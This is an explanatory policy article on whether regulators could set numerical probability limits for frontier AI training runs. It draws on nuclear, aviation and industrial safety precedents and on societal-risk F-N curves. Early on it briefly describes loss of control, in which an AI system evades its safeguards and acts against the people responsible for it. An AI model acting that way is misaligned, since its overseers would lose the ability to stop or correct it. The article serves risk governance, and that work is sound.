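# Tolerable-risk limits for individual frontier AI training runs

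## What a risk limit for a training run would be

A tolerable-risk limit is the highest probability of a serious accident that a regulator will accept when allowing an activity. Such limits are routine in dangerous industries. Nuclear regulators apply them to power stations, aviation authorities to aircraft designs, and the US Federal Aviation Administration to rocket launches. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, has no settled equivalent. A limit could be applied to each training run, the large computation that produces a new model.

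### How a training run could lead to harm

A frontier model is a neural network, a fixed arrangement of calculations with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. The weights start out random, so the model is useless at first. During training, a program feeds the network text, code and images, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Processing trillions of words this way takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further rounds of training then adapt the network to follow instructions, write software or carry out long tasks with tools. A training run here means the computation that produces a model or substantially changes one. People disagree about where a run begins and ends, which matters when a limit applies to it.

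Developers choose a model's training data, the size of its network and the amount of computing, then test the trained model to find out what it can do. Some abilities are as useful to criminals as to anyone else. For example, a model that helps chemists design medicines may also help someone design a toxin. Misuse is harm in which a person uses the model as a tool, for instance to attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. In loss of control, the AI system itself acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, perhaps by evading its safeguards, and they fail to stop or correct it. This can happen without a malicious user.

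The computation does not do the damage by itself in either case. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks, since harm also depends on who has the model, what they want and how well defended their targets are. The run creates the capability. After that, thieves can steal the weights, and customers and the company's own staff can use the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) therefore lists starting a large training run, along with releasing a model, among the few go/no-go decisions from which much of the danger could stem.

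### Probability, severity and unit

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people and the certain death of one person both amount to one expected death. But many regulators treat the large accident as worse, so a limit may set a maximum probability for each of several death tolls, with lower maximums for larger tolls.

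A risk limit needs a unit for its probability, such as per hour or per year, as well as a probability and a severity. Koessler and colleagues cite two well-known limits that use different units. In US aviation, failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death becomes unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. A year has 8,760 hours, so the nuclear limit is about 11 in a billion per hour. This makes the aviation limit about 11 times stricter, rather than the 100,000 times stricter it would appear if the units were ignored. Even then, the two limits are hardly comparable, because one concerns the loss of an aircraft and the other the death of one person.

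The same thing happens with AI. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the limit is 5 in a million and that the industry carries out 200 frontier training runs in ten years. If the limit applies to each run, the total risk permitted over the decade is about 1 in 1,000. If it applies to the whole industry each year, the total is 1 in 20,000. If it applies to each company each year and there are five companies, the total is 1 in 4,000. A limit stated only as "5 in a million" could mean any of these.

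The harm also needs to be defined carefully, because words like "catastrophic" cover a wide range. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the word in two senses. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Its Responsible Scaling Policy reserves "catastrophic risk" for extremes such as existential threats. A probability that many people would accept for the smaller event could be far too high for the larger one.

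A risk limit also needs to specify which accident scenarios it covers. Koessler and colleagues give an example from rocket launches. American rules once set three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. The new limit is more than three times as high as each old one, but the total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million.

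*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) offers a template for a complete limit: less than a given percentage chance of a given amount of economic damage per year. Where damage is hard to count, the limit can set a probability for a scenario described in words. A limit for a training run might read, again only as an illustration, "The probability that this run leads, through misuse or loss of control, to a single incident with more than 50 deaths within ten years must not exceed 5 in a million." A risk threshold is a stated maximum probability for a stated harm over a stated unit, and a per-run limit is a risk threshold whose unit is one training run.

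### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Most thresholds that AI companies and governments use are not risk limits. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three types of threshold by what someone has to measure.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, counted in arithmetic operations, above which rules apply. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations. Compute is easy to measure, and a company can forecast it before a run begins more easily than any other measure. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, and more capable models can do more damage, but both links are rough. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, points out that better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less computation than people once expected. A compute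 threshold can therefore miss dangerous models that are small, as well as catch large ones that are harmless. Both the Forum and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers safeguards or a halt. For example, the threshold might be the ability to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen. Developers check for such abilities with evaluations, which are batteries of tests that they run on the model. Evaluations are harder than counting operations and mostly have to wait until there is a model to test, but companies run them regularly. Ability is also more closely related to harm than computation is. But a capability threshold leaves out everything beyond the model, such as how many people would attempt an attack, whether they can get access, and how well hospitals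 and network defenders would cope. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. They warn that this can make thresholds too strict, since other barriers may prevent the harm. It can also make them too lax, because the risk from a model rises if the number of capable attackers doubles, even though its test scores don't change.

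A risk threshold is set directly in terms of the probability and severity of harm, so no other measure tracks harm more closely. For the pathogen example, it would be a maximum probability that someone uses the model to kill more than a stated number of people within a stated time. This probability is hard to estimate because there are few past incidents to count, experts poorly understand why AI systems fail, and the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about who might abuse them. Koessler and colleagues call current estimates highly unreliable.

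The difference between risk thresholds and capability thresholds matters for limits on individual runs because probabilities of harm, unlike capability levels, can be added across runs, at least roughly. If two hundred runs each produced a model just under a capability threshold, the combined danger could be trivial or intolerable, and finding out which would require converting the capability into a probability. Risk thresholds also put cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, whereas separate capability thresholds for hacking and biology may unintentionally allow quite different amounts of risk.

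### What companies and governments have adopted

In May 2024, at an AI summit held in Seoul by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed voluntary commitments that left the choice between these types open. Others joined later. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, commits each signatory to define thresholds beyond which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Signatories also commit not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. They may define thresholds using model capabilities, "estimates of risk", safeguards, the setting in which a model operates, or other factors, so a threshold could be a probability, provided that it is possible to assess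 whether a model has crossed it.

Companies chose capability thresholds instead. The Frontier Model Forum describes this choice as a compromise, because capabilities relate to harm more directly than computation does and are easier to measure than risk. The Forum represents companies that any limit would bind, so it has an interest in the view that risk is too hard to estimate. But Koessler and colleagues, who favour risk thresholds in principle, had already reached much the same conclusion about risk estimates.

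*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from older high-risk industries. It found that no company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and none documented how it had arrived at a tolerance. All twelve scored below 25% on defining one. The Future of Life Institute collected later policy wording, up to 3 June 2026, and found the same pattern. Several companies give a figure for the harm, but in place of a probability they give an adjective or a description of what the model can do.

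| Company | Harm in view | In place of a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths in one incident, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "High" and "Critical" capability levels |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", with no figure | Critical capability levels |
| Meta | Listed catastrophic outcomes | Whether the model could "substantially contribute" |
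| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" risk |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) comes as near as any of these to a finished limit and shows what is missing. It has a death toll and a sum of money, and then the word "non-trivial", which one reader could take to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in a million.

Some policies contain other numbers. Stelling and colleagues report that one of OpenAI's thresholds for self-improving AI is a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. xAI has set numerical limits on how its models perform in certain tests. These figures measure speed and test behaviour, and nobody has shown what probability of catastrophe corresponds to them.

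In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to work out the probability from the published wording, beginning with cyberattacks. Google DeepMind's cyberattack threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", which has the form of a statement about risk, while OpenAI's describes tasks the model can automate. To put both in the same terms, the researchers multiplied the number of attacks in a year by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage from each success, then subtracted the harm that would have happened without AI. They describe their parameter values as illustrative assumptions. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to support a figure. The companies' thresholds therefore imply some tolerated level of risk, but the published wording does not determine what that level is.

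Twenty-seven countries agreed in Seoul to develop shared risk thresholds, the UK government announced in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. The laws and codes that followed specify an amount of harm or ask companies to define their own limits, but they don't set a probability. When Jackson and colleagues surveyed the field in 2026, they found that the thresholds in use were still largely qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. Individual researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have suggested figures, but no company or government is known to have adopted a numerical probability limit for a training run by December 2026. The evidence for this is firmest up to June. Companies often revise their risk policies, and xAI issued a new *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 June 2026.

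### Three tests for a per-run limit

The lack of a numerical limit could mean that companies and governments have been slow or unwilling to set one, or that the idea does not work. Asking three questions about any proposed limit helps determine which.

A risk limit for a training run is coherent only if "the risk of this run" refers to a definite quantity. It may not, because developers build new models out of old ones and an attacker may combine models from several companies. The risk also depends on what the run is compared with. A company might count all the harm its model could contribute to, or only the harm beyond what rival models already make possible, and the two answers can be far apart. To be coherent, limits must also add up across runs to a total risk that society would accept.

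To apply the illustrative limit, an assessor has to distinguish a run that carries a risk of 5 in a million from one that carries 5 in a thousand, and it is unclear whether anyone can. Aviation regulators have accident records and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, and waiting for one would defeat the purpose of a safety policy. A rough estimate may still be useful, and Koessler and colleagues suggest using it to help set capability thresholds, but a limit that alone determines whether a run may start requires a much better estimate.

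*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) reports the view that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold and that public authorities should be able to enforce it. It also warns that companies may underestimate their risks, intentionally or not, to stay below the threshold. A risk estimate depends on many judgements, and the company makes most of them. If a result of 6 in a million would cancel a run on which the company has already spent heavily, it has a strong incentive to revise its assumptions until the estimate falls to 4 in a million.

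## How safety regulators choose a tolerable probability

Britain's limits on industrial risk grew out of a public inquiry into a proposed nuclear power station, Sizewell B. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, publish the levels of risk it would tolerate. Many experts had believed that ordinary people could not understand such figures, or that discussing them would only provoke opposition, but HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988. HSE invited public comments, and a second inquiry, into a station at Hinkley Point, examined the document. HSE issued a revised version in 1992 and later extended the approach to the other hazards it regulated.

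### Britain's three regions of risk

HSE usually measured risk as the chance that a given person dies in a year, and sorted risks into three regions. In the highest region, a risk was unacceptable whatever the benefits, and HSE would rule the activity out unless the operator could make it safer or there were exceptional reasons to keep it. In the lowest region, risks were "broadly acceptable" because people take them in daily life without changing their behaviour. A risk in between was tolerable if it was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), meaning that the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. HSE deliberately used "tolerable" as a weaker term than "acceptable", for a risk that people live with for some benefit while expecting someone to control it and reduce it further where possible.

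HSE set the upper limit for workers by looking at the most dangerous jobs in the country. A yearly risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any large group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more, so HSE made 1 in 1,000 the limit. It judged, without a calculation, that the limit should be at least ten times lower for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. This gave 1 in 10,000, which HSE noted happened to match the average risk of dying in a road accident.

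The lower boundary, 1 in a million, is roughly the yearly risk of dying from an electric shock at home. It is very small compared with a person's total risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime.

| Yearly risk of death | Everyday comparison | HSE's use of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | High-risk jobs in industries such as mining | Limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Road accidents | Limit for the public near any large plant |
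| 1 in 100,000 | Work in the safest parts of industry | Benchmark for new nuclear stations |
| 1 in 1 million | Gas fires and explosions at home | Broadly acceptable |
| 1 in 10 million | Lightning | None |

The benchmark for new nuclear stations came from the Hinkley Point inquiry, whose inspector, Michael Barnes, wanted to limit the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for large plants in general but adopted Barnes's figure for new nuclear stations, reasoning that they could broadly achieve it and assessors could measure it. The limit therefore depended partly on what engineers could achieve, as well as on what people would tolerate. Barnes also suggested capping the average risk to a plant's workers at 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a limit because counting more staff who never go near radiation would lower the average without making anyone safer.

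In practice the upper limits affected few decisions, and HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) acknowledges that they "rarely bite". The yearly risk of death in 1999–2000 was about 1 in 21,000 in construction and 1 in 15,000 in mining and quarrying, both far below the limit for workers. HSE had derived its limits from the activities that were hardest to control, and most industries did much better. HSE also sometimes acted when the average risk was low. Domestic gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million members of the public a year, which was within the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took action against landlords who skipped safety checks, because their tenants faced a much higher risk than average.

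Most of the pressure on operators therefore came from ALARP and from established good practice, which HSE expected whatever the risk estimate. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, explained how inspectors applied ALARP to chemical works and other sites with major accident hazards. Inspectors asked what more the operator could do and why it had not done so. An operator could reject a measure as too expensive only by showing that its cost was grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The guidance valued each death avoided at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that costs might have to reach ten times the benefit to count as grossly disproportionate, with the highest multiples for risks near the intolerable limit.

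In an invented example, a safety valve lowers the yearly risk of death for each of 100 neighbours from 5 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Over 20 years it would prevent 0.06 deaths on average, a benefit valued at about £99,000. With a multiple of ten, the operator has to fit the valve unless it costs more than about £990,000. With a multiple of two, that limit falls to about £198,000. The guidance didn't make clear how the multiple should rise with the risk, so two careful inspectors could disagree about whether the operator had to fit the valve.

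### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began with the principle that living near a nuclear station should not add significantly to anyone's risk of death, then had to put a number on "significantly". American law requires "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and until 1975 there was no method for estimating the overall risk from a reactor. After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, the agency faced demands to explain how safe a reactor had to be. *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, an NRC history from August 2025, describes how the agency responded. An expert advisory committee proposed trial figures in 1980. NRC then held two workshops with industry, public-interest groups and academics, published a draft, tested a revised version for two years, and adopted its final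 policy in 1986.

The policy has two numerical goals. For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Later industry guidance converts these into yearly risks of 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million, which implies background risks of 5 in 10,000 for accidents and 2 in 1,000 for cancer. NRC chose 0.1% because it expected that people living or working near a plant would have no special concern about it at that level of risk. It added that a plant above 0.1% would not necessarily pose a significant extra risk, so the figure is cautious by an unknown margin.

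The health goals are hard to apply to a single plant because an analyst has to estimate how often the core might be damaged, whether the containment building would hold, where the wind would carry the radioactive material and who would still be there. The NRC therefore looked for simpler targets for the earlier steps in this sequence. Chilk (1990), the Commission's secretary, told the staff in *SECY-89-102* that a core-damage probability below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year appeared to be a very useful benchmark. The nuclear industry's trade body had proposed the same figure in 1981, after considering how often the country could tolerate another accident like Three Mile Island. It wanted such accidents to be several decades apart across all the reactors it expected to be running.

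The NRC had more trouble setting a limit for large releases of radioactivity. In its 1986 policy, it suggested a maximum of 1 in a million per reactor-year but did not define "large". Its staff worked on a definition until 1993, then gave up because they concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it stood in for. In 1997 they proposed counting only large early releases, those that escape before the people nearby can evacuate, with a guideline of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. They chose this figure to meet the goal for prompt deaths without being unduly strict. If a release happens once in 100,000 years, a neighbour's yearly risk stays within 5 in 10 million as long as the release kills no more than one in twenty of the people within a mile.

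The Commission uses the goals to judge whether its regulations are strict enough, and its staff use the subsidiary figures when they assess proposed changes to plants. None of these figures is a condition of a reactor's licence, because the Commission decided in 1990 that risk estimates were too uncertain for that. The 1986 policy was still in force, unchanged, in August 2025.

### One in a billion per flight-hour

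Aviation regulators derived their limit from past accident rates. Their guidance for designers of large aircraft, known by its rule number, 25.1309, explains how. Records showed about one serious accident per million flight-hours from operational and airframe causes. Failures of aircraft systems, such as the flight controls, accounted for about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million flight-hours, and the regulators decided that new designs should do no worse. But nobody could tell whether an aircraft met this target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. To give each design team something to work to, the regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential catastrophic failures and divided the target equally among them, which limits each failure to a probability of one in a billion per flight-hour.

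According to the guidance, the figure of 100 is arbitrary. If an aircraft has 300 such failures, each at the limit, their combined probability is three times the target. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to a single type of failure, so the risk that regulators were prepared to accept from all of an aircraft's systems together is about 100 times higher.

### Methods and objections

HSE recognised that its comparisons with road accidents and electric shocks have a weakness, because people do not treat equal probabilities of death equally. People mind a danger more if they dread it, do not understand it or cannot escape it, and they put up with much higher risks when they choose them. HSE therefore used everyday comparisons as rough boundaries, set a stricter limit for risks that other people impose, and left the final weighing of risks against benefits to Parliament and the public.

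Comparing risks person by person also leaves out how many people die at once. The illustrative 200 training runs in ten years, each with a risk of 5 in a million, amount to 20 runs a year with a combined yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. If the catastrophe were human extinction, each person's yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, the most that HSE would tolerate from one large plant. Yet the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%. If each catastrophe instead killed 50 people somewhere in the world, the average person's yearly risk would be less than 1 in a trillion, far inside the broadly acceptable region. HSE's limits for individual risk are inadequate for either case, and HSE had a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people.

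Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, tried to infer tolerable levels of risk from people's behaviour. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared death rates from activities such as driving, flying and hunting with estimates of their benefits in money. He concluded that, for similar benefits, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. This approach, called revealed preference, assumes that society has found a reasonable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. According to the NRC, Starr had two figures for nuclear plants by 1981. The ceiling was a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000, similar to the routine risks that people normally accept. The design target was 1 in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards. He left the wide gap to allow for errors in the estimates.

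The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues tested Starr's assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and judge how safe each ought to be. The participants generally thought the existing risks too high. People may put up with a danger without approving of it, because they don't know about it or have no alternative. One reply is that people don't have to make real sacrifices when they answer a survey, as they do when they act. I think most regulators would agree that a better reply is to treat past risk as a ceiling rather than a target, as ALARP does.

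Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a further reduction in risk with its benefit. Used alone, it sets no upper limit on risk, so a profitable enough activity could justify almost any risk, even to people who get none of the profit. The result also depends on the price put on safety. In 1981 the American nuclear trade body suggested that plants spend up to $100 to avoid each person-rem, a unit of radiation dose added up over everyone exposed. NRC's trial policy two years later used $1,000. HSE's solution was to allow the calculation only below a fixed risk limit and to weight it in favour of safety.

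The people who respond to a consultation may not resemble the people at risk. HSE received just over 150 responses to the draft of its 2001 framework, many from organisations replying on behalf of several interested parties. But HSE argued that experts alone should not decide whether a risk is tolerable, and that the people who bear the risk are entitled to take part in the decision. Public examination can also change the result, as it did when Barnes's figure became the benchmark for new nuclear stations.

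In their book *Acceptable Risk* (1981), Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues went further, arguing that no method can identify an acceptable level of risk, because people choose between options and risk is only one feature of each. A patient may agree to a dangerous operation because the disease is worse, then refuse the same operation once a safer treatment exists. This is a strong argument against a universal limit, but a weaker one against a limit for one class of activity, where the benefits and alternatives are roughly known and a regulator can revise the figure when they change.

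### Compton's three in a million

An early example of a limit for a global catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project. Before the first atomic bomb test in July 1945, the project's physicists considered whether the explosion might start a runaway nuclear reaction in the air or the oceans. Arthur Compton, who led one of the project's laboratories, later described the episode to the novelist Pearl Buck, who published his account in *The American Weekly* in 1959.

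Later reports disagree about the number. Horgan writes in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. Buck's article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, has a figure nine times higher. She writes that Compton would not proceed if the chances of vaporising the earth were "more than approximately three in one million", and adds that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" and the project continued. Nautilus gives the same account of her article. Compton's figure was therefore a limit of three in a million, and the estimate was slightly below it.

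That estimate has no visible basis. A 1946 report by three of the project's physicists found on physical grounds that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely, but it contained no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later wrote that igniting the atmosphere was impossible. When the physicist Adrian Kent enquired in 2000, Bethe suggested through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, still thinks Compton probably stated it, since he apparently never corrected Buck. If so, Compton presumably believed that three in a million was about the highest risk the wartime project could justify.

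Compton's limit is still a poor precedent. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three in a million chance of killing them all meant about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The probability is close to the illustrative limit of 5 in a million per training run, but the training-run limit is for an incident that kills more than 50 people. The public also didn't learn of Compton's limit until 14 years after the test.

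Kent found a similar problem in the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, around 2000. Physicists reviewing the danger derived several upper bounds on the chance that the collider would destroy the Earth. They initially said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left a comfortable margin of error, but removed the statement after Kent criticised it. He recommends agreeing on acceptable limits well before anyone proposes a risky experiment, in debates that include experts with no stake in it.

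### What the regulators had to go on

HSE, NRC and the aviation authorities largely understood the hazards they regulated. HSE had yearly death rates for whole industries, and the aviation authorities had a long record of crashes. NRC had few reactor accidents to count, but engineers could trace how a core might melt and collect failure rates for the parts involved. NRC's 1983 policy excluded sabotage and the diversion of nuclear material because there was no basis for measuring those risks. It would be hard to exclude deliberate misuse from a limit for AI in the same way, because misuse is one of the main harms the limit would have to cover.

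In all three cases a public body also chose the number, published its reasons and could revise it. A government could do the same for AI training runs now by comparing a proposed limit with everyday risks. Unlike aviation's method, which starts from a past accident rate, this comparison doesn't require a record of AI disasters.

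## How much stricter the limit should be for larger accidents

Many regulators would try harder to prevent one accident that kills 1,000 people than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, and some build that preference into their limits. Safety engineers use the term "societal risk" for the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. For a training run, the question is how far the permitted probability should fall as the possible death toll rises from 50 people to everyone alive.

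### Drawing an F-N curve

The usual tool is the F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. To draw one, an analyst lists a site's possible accidents, estimates how often each would happen and how many people it would kill, then adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest. For example, an invented chemical works has three possible accidents. On average, a fire kills 5 people once in 1,000 years, an explosion kills 50 once in 10,000 years, and a toxic cloud kills 500 once in 40,000 years.

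Only the cloud kills 500 or more people, so F for 500 deaths is 1 in 40,000 a year. The cloud and the explosion both kill 50 or more, and their frequencies add up to 1 in 8,000. All three accidents kill at least 5, which brings the total to about 1 in 890. On a graph these figures form a staircase that descends to the right. Both axes normally go up in multiples of ten because the numbers cover a wide range. The regulator draws a limit on the same graph, usually a straight line, and the works passes only if no part of its staircase rises above the line.

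Britain's limit began as a single combination of death toll and frequency. HSE regarded the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency was above 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure came from a decision about a cluster of industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. The limit applies to everything that one company controls on one site, or to a whole pipeline or railway line that carries dangerous goods, rather than to each possible accident.

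According to *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018), HSE's later guidance extended the limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for 50 deaths into a line with a slope of −1, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. The limit for N deaths is 0.01/N a year, because 50 deaths multiplied by 1 in 5,000 is 0.01. A second line, 100 times lower, marks where the risk becomes broadly acceptable, which for 50 deaths is 1 in 500,000 a year.

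Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that a single accident carries the same risk (frequency multiplied by deaths) at any point on a line with a slope of −1. The British line has this slope, so its limit falls only in proportion to the number of people an accident kills. At a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be 100 times rarer. *Societal risk criteria*, an article from the safety consultancy TÜV, notes that a steep line builds in an aversion to multiple deaths and favours designs with less potential for a very large accident. For example, a chemical works might store less of its most toxic material.

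The table compares the invented works with two lines that both pass through HSE's point.

| Deaths | Accidents counted | Yearly frequency | Limit at slope −1 | Limit at slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | Fire, explosion, cloud | 1 in 890 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 50 or more | Explosion, cloud | 1 in 8,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 500 or more | Cloud | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

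The works fail both tests because of the toxic cloud. With a slope of −1, the cloud is only slightly too frequent, and a modest improvement would be enough to pass. The cloud is 12.5 times too frequent with a slope of −2, so the company might have to redesign or move the works.

The Netherlands uses a slope of −2 and starts from a lower point. The Dutch criterion for a hazardous site is 10^-3 divided by N squared, which allows accidents with 10 or more deaths once in 100,000 years and those with 100 or more once in 10 million years. For 50 or more deaths, the limit is once in 2.5 million years, 500 times stricter than HSE's. Some of this difference may come from how each country calculates risk. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU* reports that different models can give different levels of risk for the same type of plant. The Dutch responded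 by standardising the method, because they considered comparable results more important than absolute accuracy. Whether a site meets the Dutch limit therefore depends partly on the prescribed method.

The illustrative limit for AI adds up to 1 in 10,000 a year across 20 training runs. If the whole industry counted as one hazardous site, that total would be half the risk HSE tolerated and 250 times the risk the Dutch criterion allows.

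A run could meet a limit for "more than 50 deaths" even if the entire 5 in a million were a chance of killing everyone. Lower limits for larger death tolls would prevent this. For an incident with 5,000 or more deaths, a slope of −1 reduces the illustrative per-run limit to 5 in 100 million, and a slope of −2 reduces it to 5 in 10 billion.

### Reasons for extra strictness

One argument for a slope steeper than −1 is that a large accident does damage beyond the deaths. A country's hospitals can treat the victims of 1,000 separate accidents over a year, but a single disaster with 1,000 dead and many more injured may overwhelm a region. It can also kill most of the people who would have looked after the survivors, run local services and rebuilt.

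Adding up individual deaths leaves out the permanent losses that a large accident can cause. A town that loses a few people each year carries on, but it may never recover if most of its people die in a day.

Large accidents also cause more public concern. *Evaluating Technological Risk* (Lathrop, 1981) describes a proposed liquefied natural gas import terminal at Oxnard, California. A technical analysis found that the site was very safe, but it also estimated that the worst credible accident, which would require an extremely improbable series of events, could kill up to 70,000 people. Politicians focused on that figure and required the terminal to be far from any city, which ruled out Oxnard.

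The politicians may have doubted the probability, though an engineer might say they ignored it. Doubt would have been reasonable, since estimates are least reliable for accidents that have never happened. O'Donnell (2009), in *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment*, a paper from within HSE, makes the related point that measures giving extra weight to large accidents become less accurate as the death toll rises. A stricter limit for large accidents can provide a margin for error, but a regulator could also add that margin openly, without claiming that each death in a large accident matters more.

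### What the critics found

Whether people are averse to large accidents is uncertain. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk*, considered a choice between two situations. In one, exactly one member of a group will die, but nobody knows who. In the other, each of the N members faces a separate risk of 1 in N. The expected number of deaths is one in both, but with separate risks in a large group there is about a 26% chance that two or more people die. Most of the people they surveyed showed an aversion to the larger loss. This is some evidence of catastrophe aversion, but the likely outcomes ranged only from no deaths to a handful, so we can infer little from it about how people would regard thousands of deaths.

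A literature review for HSE, which O'Donnell summarises, found little evidence that society is averse to multiple deaths as such. People react more strongly to accidents they dread, that suggest further danger, or for which they can blame a company or the government. A second study for HSE found some support for considering accident size in the overall decision, but the balance of opinion was against including it in the numerical estimate of risk. The sample limits HSE was then testing for planning decisions included no extra aversion to larger accidents.

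Many proposals treated the social cost of an accident with N deaths as proportional to N raised to some power, where a power above 1 gives large accidents extra weight. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984) that no function of the number of deaths was adequate, partly because accidents are signals of future trouble. The accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths, but it showed that a reactor could fail in ways its operators did not understand, and it changed nuclear regulation. An AI incident with no deaths could be just as alarming if it revealed a flaw that many models share, but a limit based only on death tolls would ignore it.

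Giving extra weight to large accidents can also increase the total number of deaths. A slope of −2 roughly corresponds to squaring the death toll, which makes one accident that kills 100 people as bad as 10,000 accidents that kill one person each. A regulator that applied this consistently would spend its budget on preventing the one large accident even if the same money could prevent 9,000 deaths in separate accidents.

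Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, found a conflict between catastrophe aversion and fairness. He proved that anyone who wants to spread risk evenly, and who judges outcomes by the number of deaths alone, must be willing to gamble on larger losses. For example, one policy might be certain to kill the first of two people and spare the second, while another gives each an independent 50% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is one under both policies, and the second seems fairer. But the second has a 25% chance of killing both people, a 50% chance of killing one and a 25% chance of killing neither.

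Let D be the harm from one death and E the harm from two deaths together. The unequal policy always causes one death, so its harm is D. The equal policy has a one-half chance of causing one death and a one-quarter chance of causing two, so its average harm is D/2 + E/4. This is less than D only if E is less than 2D, so anyone who prefers the equal policy must count two deaths together as less than twice as bad as one. Someone averse to catastrophes counts them as more than twice as bad, so nobody who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths can hold both views.

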